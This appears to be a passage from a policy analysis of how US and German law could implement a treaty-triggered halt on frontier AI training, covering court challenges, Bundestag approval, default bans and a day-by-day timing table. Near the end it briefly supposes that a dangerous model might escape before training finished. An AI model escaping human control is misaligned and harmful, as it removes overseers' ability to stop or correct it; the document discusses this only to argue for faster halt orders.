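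Sending all challenges to one court stops laboratories from shopping for a sympathetic judge. The July FRONTIER bill would send them to the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The AI Kill Switch Act would send them straight to the D.C. Circuit, which removes one stage. Neither route delays the start of a halt if filing a case does not suspend the order.

Congress may even be able to bar courts from suspending a halt while they review it. A wartime price control law of 1942 sent challenges to a special court and barred it from suspending the controls before it ruled. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), though it relied heavily on the fact that the country was at war. A modern court would accept such a bar more readily if the law also set a short deadline for judgment, say 30 days. Nobody can penalise judges for missing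 that deadline, so the law should state that the halt continues until they rule.

German legislators used both devices in 2022, when they sent disputes about new liquefied gas terminals directly to the Federal Administrative Court and provided that a lawsuit would not suspend a permit. They could do the same for a halt, but they could not prevent a company from asking the court for interim relief or going to the Constitutional Court afterwards.

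### Germany: act first, vote within days

Germany's rules for sending soldiers abroad show how a parliament can keep control of an urgent decision. Under a 2005 statute, the Bundestag can accept or reject the government's request but not amend it. If the government has already sent soldiers because danger was imminent, it must ask for consent without delay and bring them home if the Bundestag refuses.

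German soldiers began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, nine days before the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August. Even the normal procedure can be quick. In 2015 the cabinet agreed on 1 December to join operations against Islamic State in Syria, and the Bundestag voted on 4 December.

A German halt law could let a minister issue the halt order at once and make it lapse unless the Bundestag approved it within ten days. This would largely address the concern, left open by the Lisbon judgment, that parliament must also decide on the timing. German law lets parliament make a minister's regulation depend on the Bundestag's approval, so the Bundestag can keep the kind of control that *Chadha* denies to the House of Representatives. But if the Bundestag refused, Germany would breach the treaty.

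The 2005 statute also has a shortcut for minor deployments, which go ahead unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members asks for a debate within seven days. Drafters should not copy it, because it treats silence as approval. They also should not leave the vote to a small committee. In 2012 the Constitutional Court rejected most of an arrangement that let nine of the Bundestag's 620 members take urgent decisions on euro rescue loans, because it excluded all the other members from those decisions.

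Parliament could also give Germany's representative instructions in advance. Under the statute on the euro rescue fund, the representative may agree to major decisions only after the full Bundestag has approved them, and must otherwise vote against. For an AI treaty, the Bundestag could give a standing instruction to support a finding only if the tests named in the German statute had produced the specified results. This would add no delay, but it would control the outcome only if Germany had a veto. The instruction should go to a diplomat on a political council, because a finding loses its scientific value if a parliament tells the evaluators what to conclude.

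### The default ban

Under a default ban, the network can only lift a restriction, and American courts have been more willing to uphold that power than the power to impose one. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the owners of two-thirds of a street's frontage dictate how far back their neighbours had to build. Five years later, in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. Chicago*, it upheld a city ban on billboards in residential blocks that most owners on a block could agree to waive.

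The distinction has limits. A Seattle rule allowed a home for the elderly poor only if two-thirds of the neighbours consented, and in 1928 the Court struck that down too. The city had not found such homes harmful, and the neighbours could refuse out of selfishness or caprice. If Congress bans training by default, it should therefore set out its own reasons for considering the training dangerous and give the network a standard for lifting the ban. The standard should be more specific than "safe enough", which is no clearer than "unacceptable risk". A laboratory that failed to get permission would argue that foreign experts were keeping it idle without a rule, so an American official should also make the final decision on lifting the ban.

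Giving a body the power to lift the ban is also a delegation, because that body would decide how much danger the public must accept. In the United States, a court might never review a premature lifting, because hardly anyone could challenge it. The laboratories would welcome the decision, and a citizen whose only complaint was fear of advanced AI would probably lack the injury needed to sue.

Lifting a ban might also be hard to reverse. In 1809 Congress banned trade with Britain and France and let the President lift the ban for whichever country stopped violating American neutral commerce. James Madison lifted it for Britain after the British envoy in Washington promised that his government would comply. The British government disowned the promise, and in August Madison had to proclaim that the ban still applied because Britain had never met the condition. If an AI network could restore a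 ban it had lifted, it would from then on hold an ordinary direct trigger, with the power to impose the ban itself. Congress could avoid this by making every permission temporary. If permission lasted twelve months, the ban would return automatically unless the network and the Secretary renewed the permission.

A default ban should also make procedural claims easier to defeat. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what entitlement a laboratory has to develop a model, and when that entitlement begins. Under a default ban, a laboratory would have no entitlement until it received permission, so refusing permission would take less from it than ordering it to stop a run it had lawfully begun.

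German judges would ask whether parliament had justified a ban on an activity whose danger was still unproven. A 1978 nuclear case offers some help, although it involved no foreign body. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to build or run a reactor without a licence, and the Constitutional Court upheld it for a new type of reactor whose risks nobody could fully foresee. The court reasoned that parliament had taken the basic decision itself and could require protection according to the current state of science without spelling out every detail. A ban on frontier training could rest on similar reasoning, but parliament would need evidence that the risk was more than speculative.

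The main drawback of a default ban is political. Mark and Scher note that governments tend to act after disasters, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The annotations to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website reject merely keeping the option to halt later, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, the evidence needed to trigger a conditional treaty may never arrive in time, but if it is wrong, a default ban needlessly gives up years of useful research.

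On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues note, so a state ban could operate alongside them.

A legislature unwilling to ban training immediately could pass a ban now that takes effect on a later date, such as 1 January 2029, unless the network and a national official have found the training safe by then. Courts would have time to rule before the ban began. But the date would be a guess, and the danger might arrive before the ban took effect.

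### Counting the days

Suppose the network publishes its finding on the evening of day 0. The table assumes that the American Secretary uses all seven days and then follows the time limits in the July FRONTIER bill, and that the German minister needs three days. The table leaves out lawsuits.

| Design | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trigger | Training is illegal from day 1 | Illegal from day 1 if the finding appears in the official gazette that night; from about day 4 if the Bundestag must vote first |
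| Confirmed trigger | Illegal from day 7; the provisional order lapses on day 52 without a final order, which lasts until day 142 at the latest unless renewed | Illegal from day 3; lapses on day 13 unless the Bundestag has approved it |
| Default ban | Already illegal on day 0 | Already illegal on day 0 |

A confirmed trigger therefore delays the halt in the United States by six days compared with a direct one. If a training run takes 90 days and companies start their runs at random times, about one run in fifteen would finish in those six days. The order could remove most of the incentive to hurry by also prohibiting the use of any model whose training passed 10^26 FLOP after day 0. That would not help if the training itself were dangerous, for example because the model might escape before training finished. In that case, the Secretary should be able to issue a provisional order within hours,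 with the seven days only as an outer limit.
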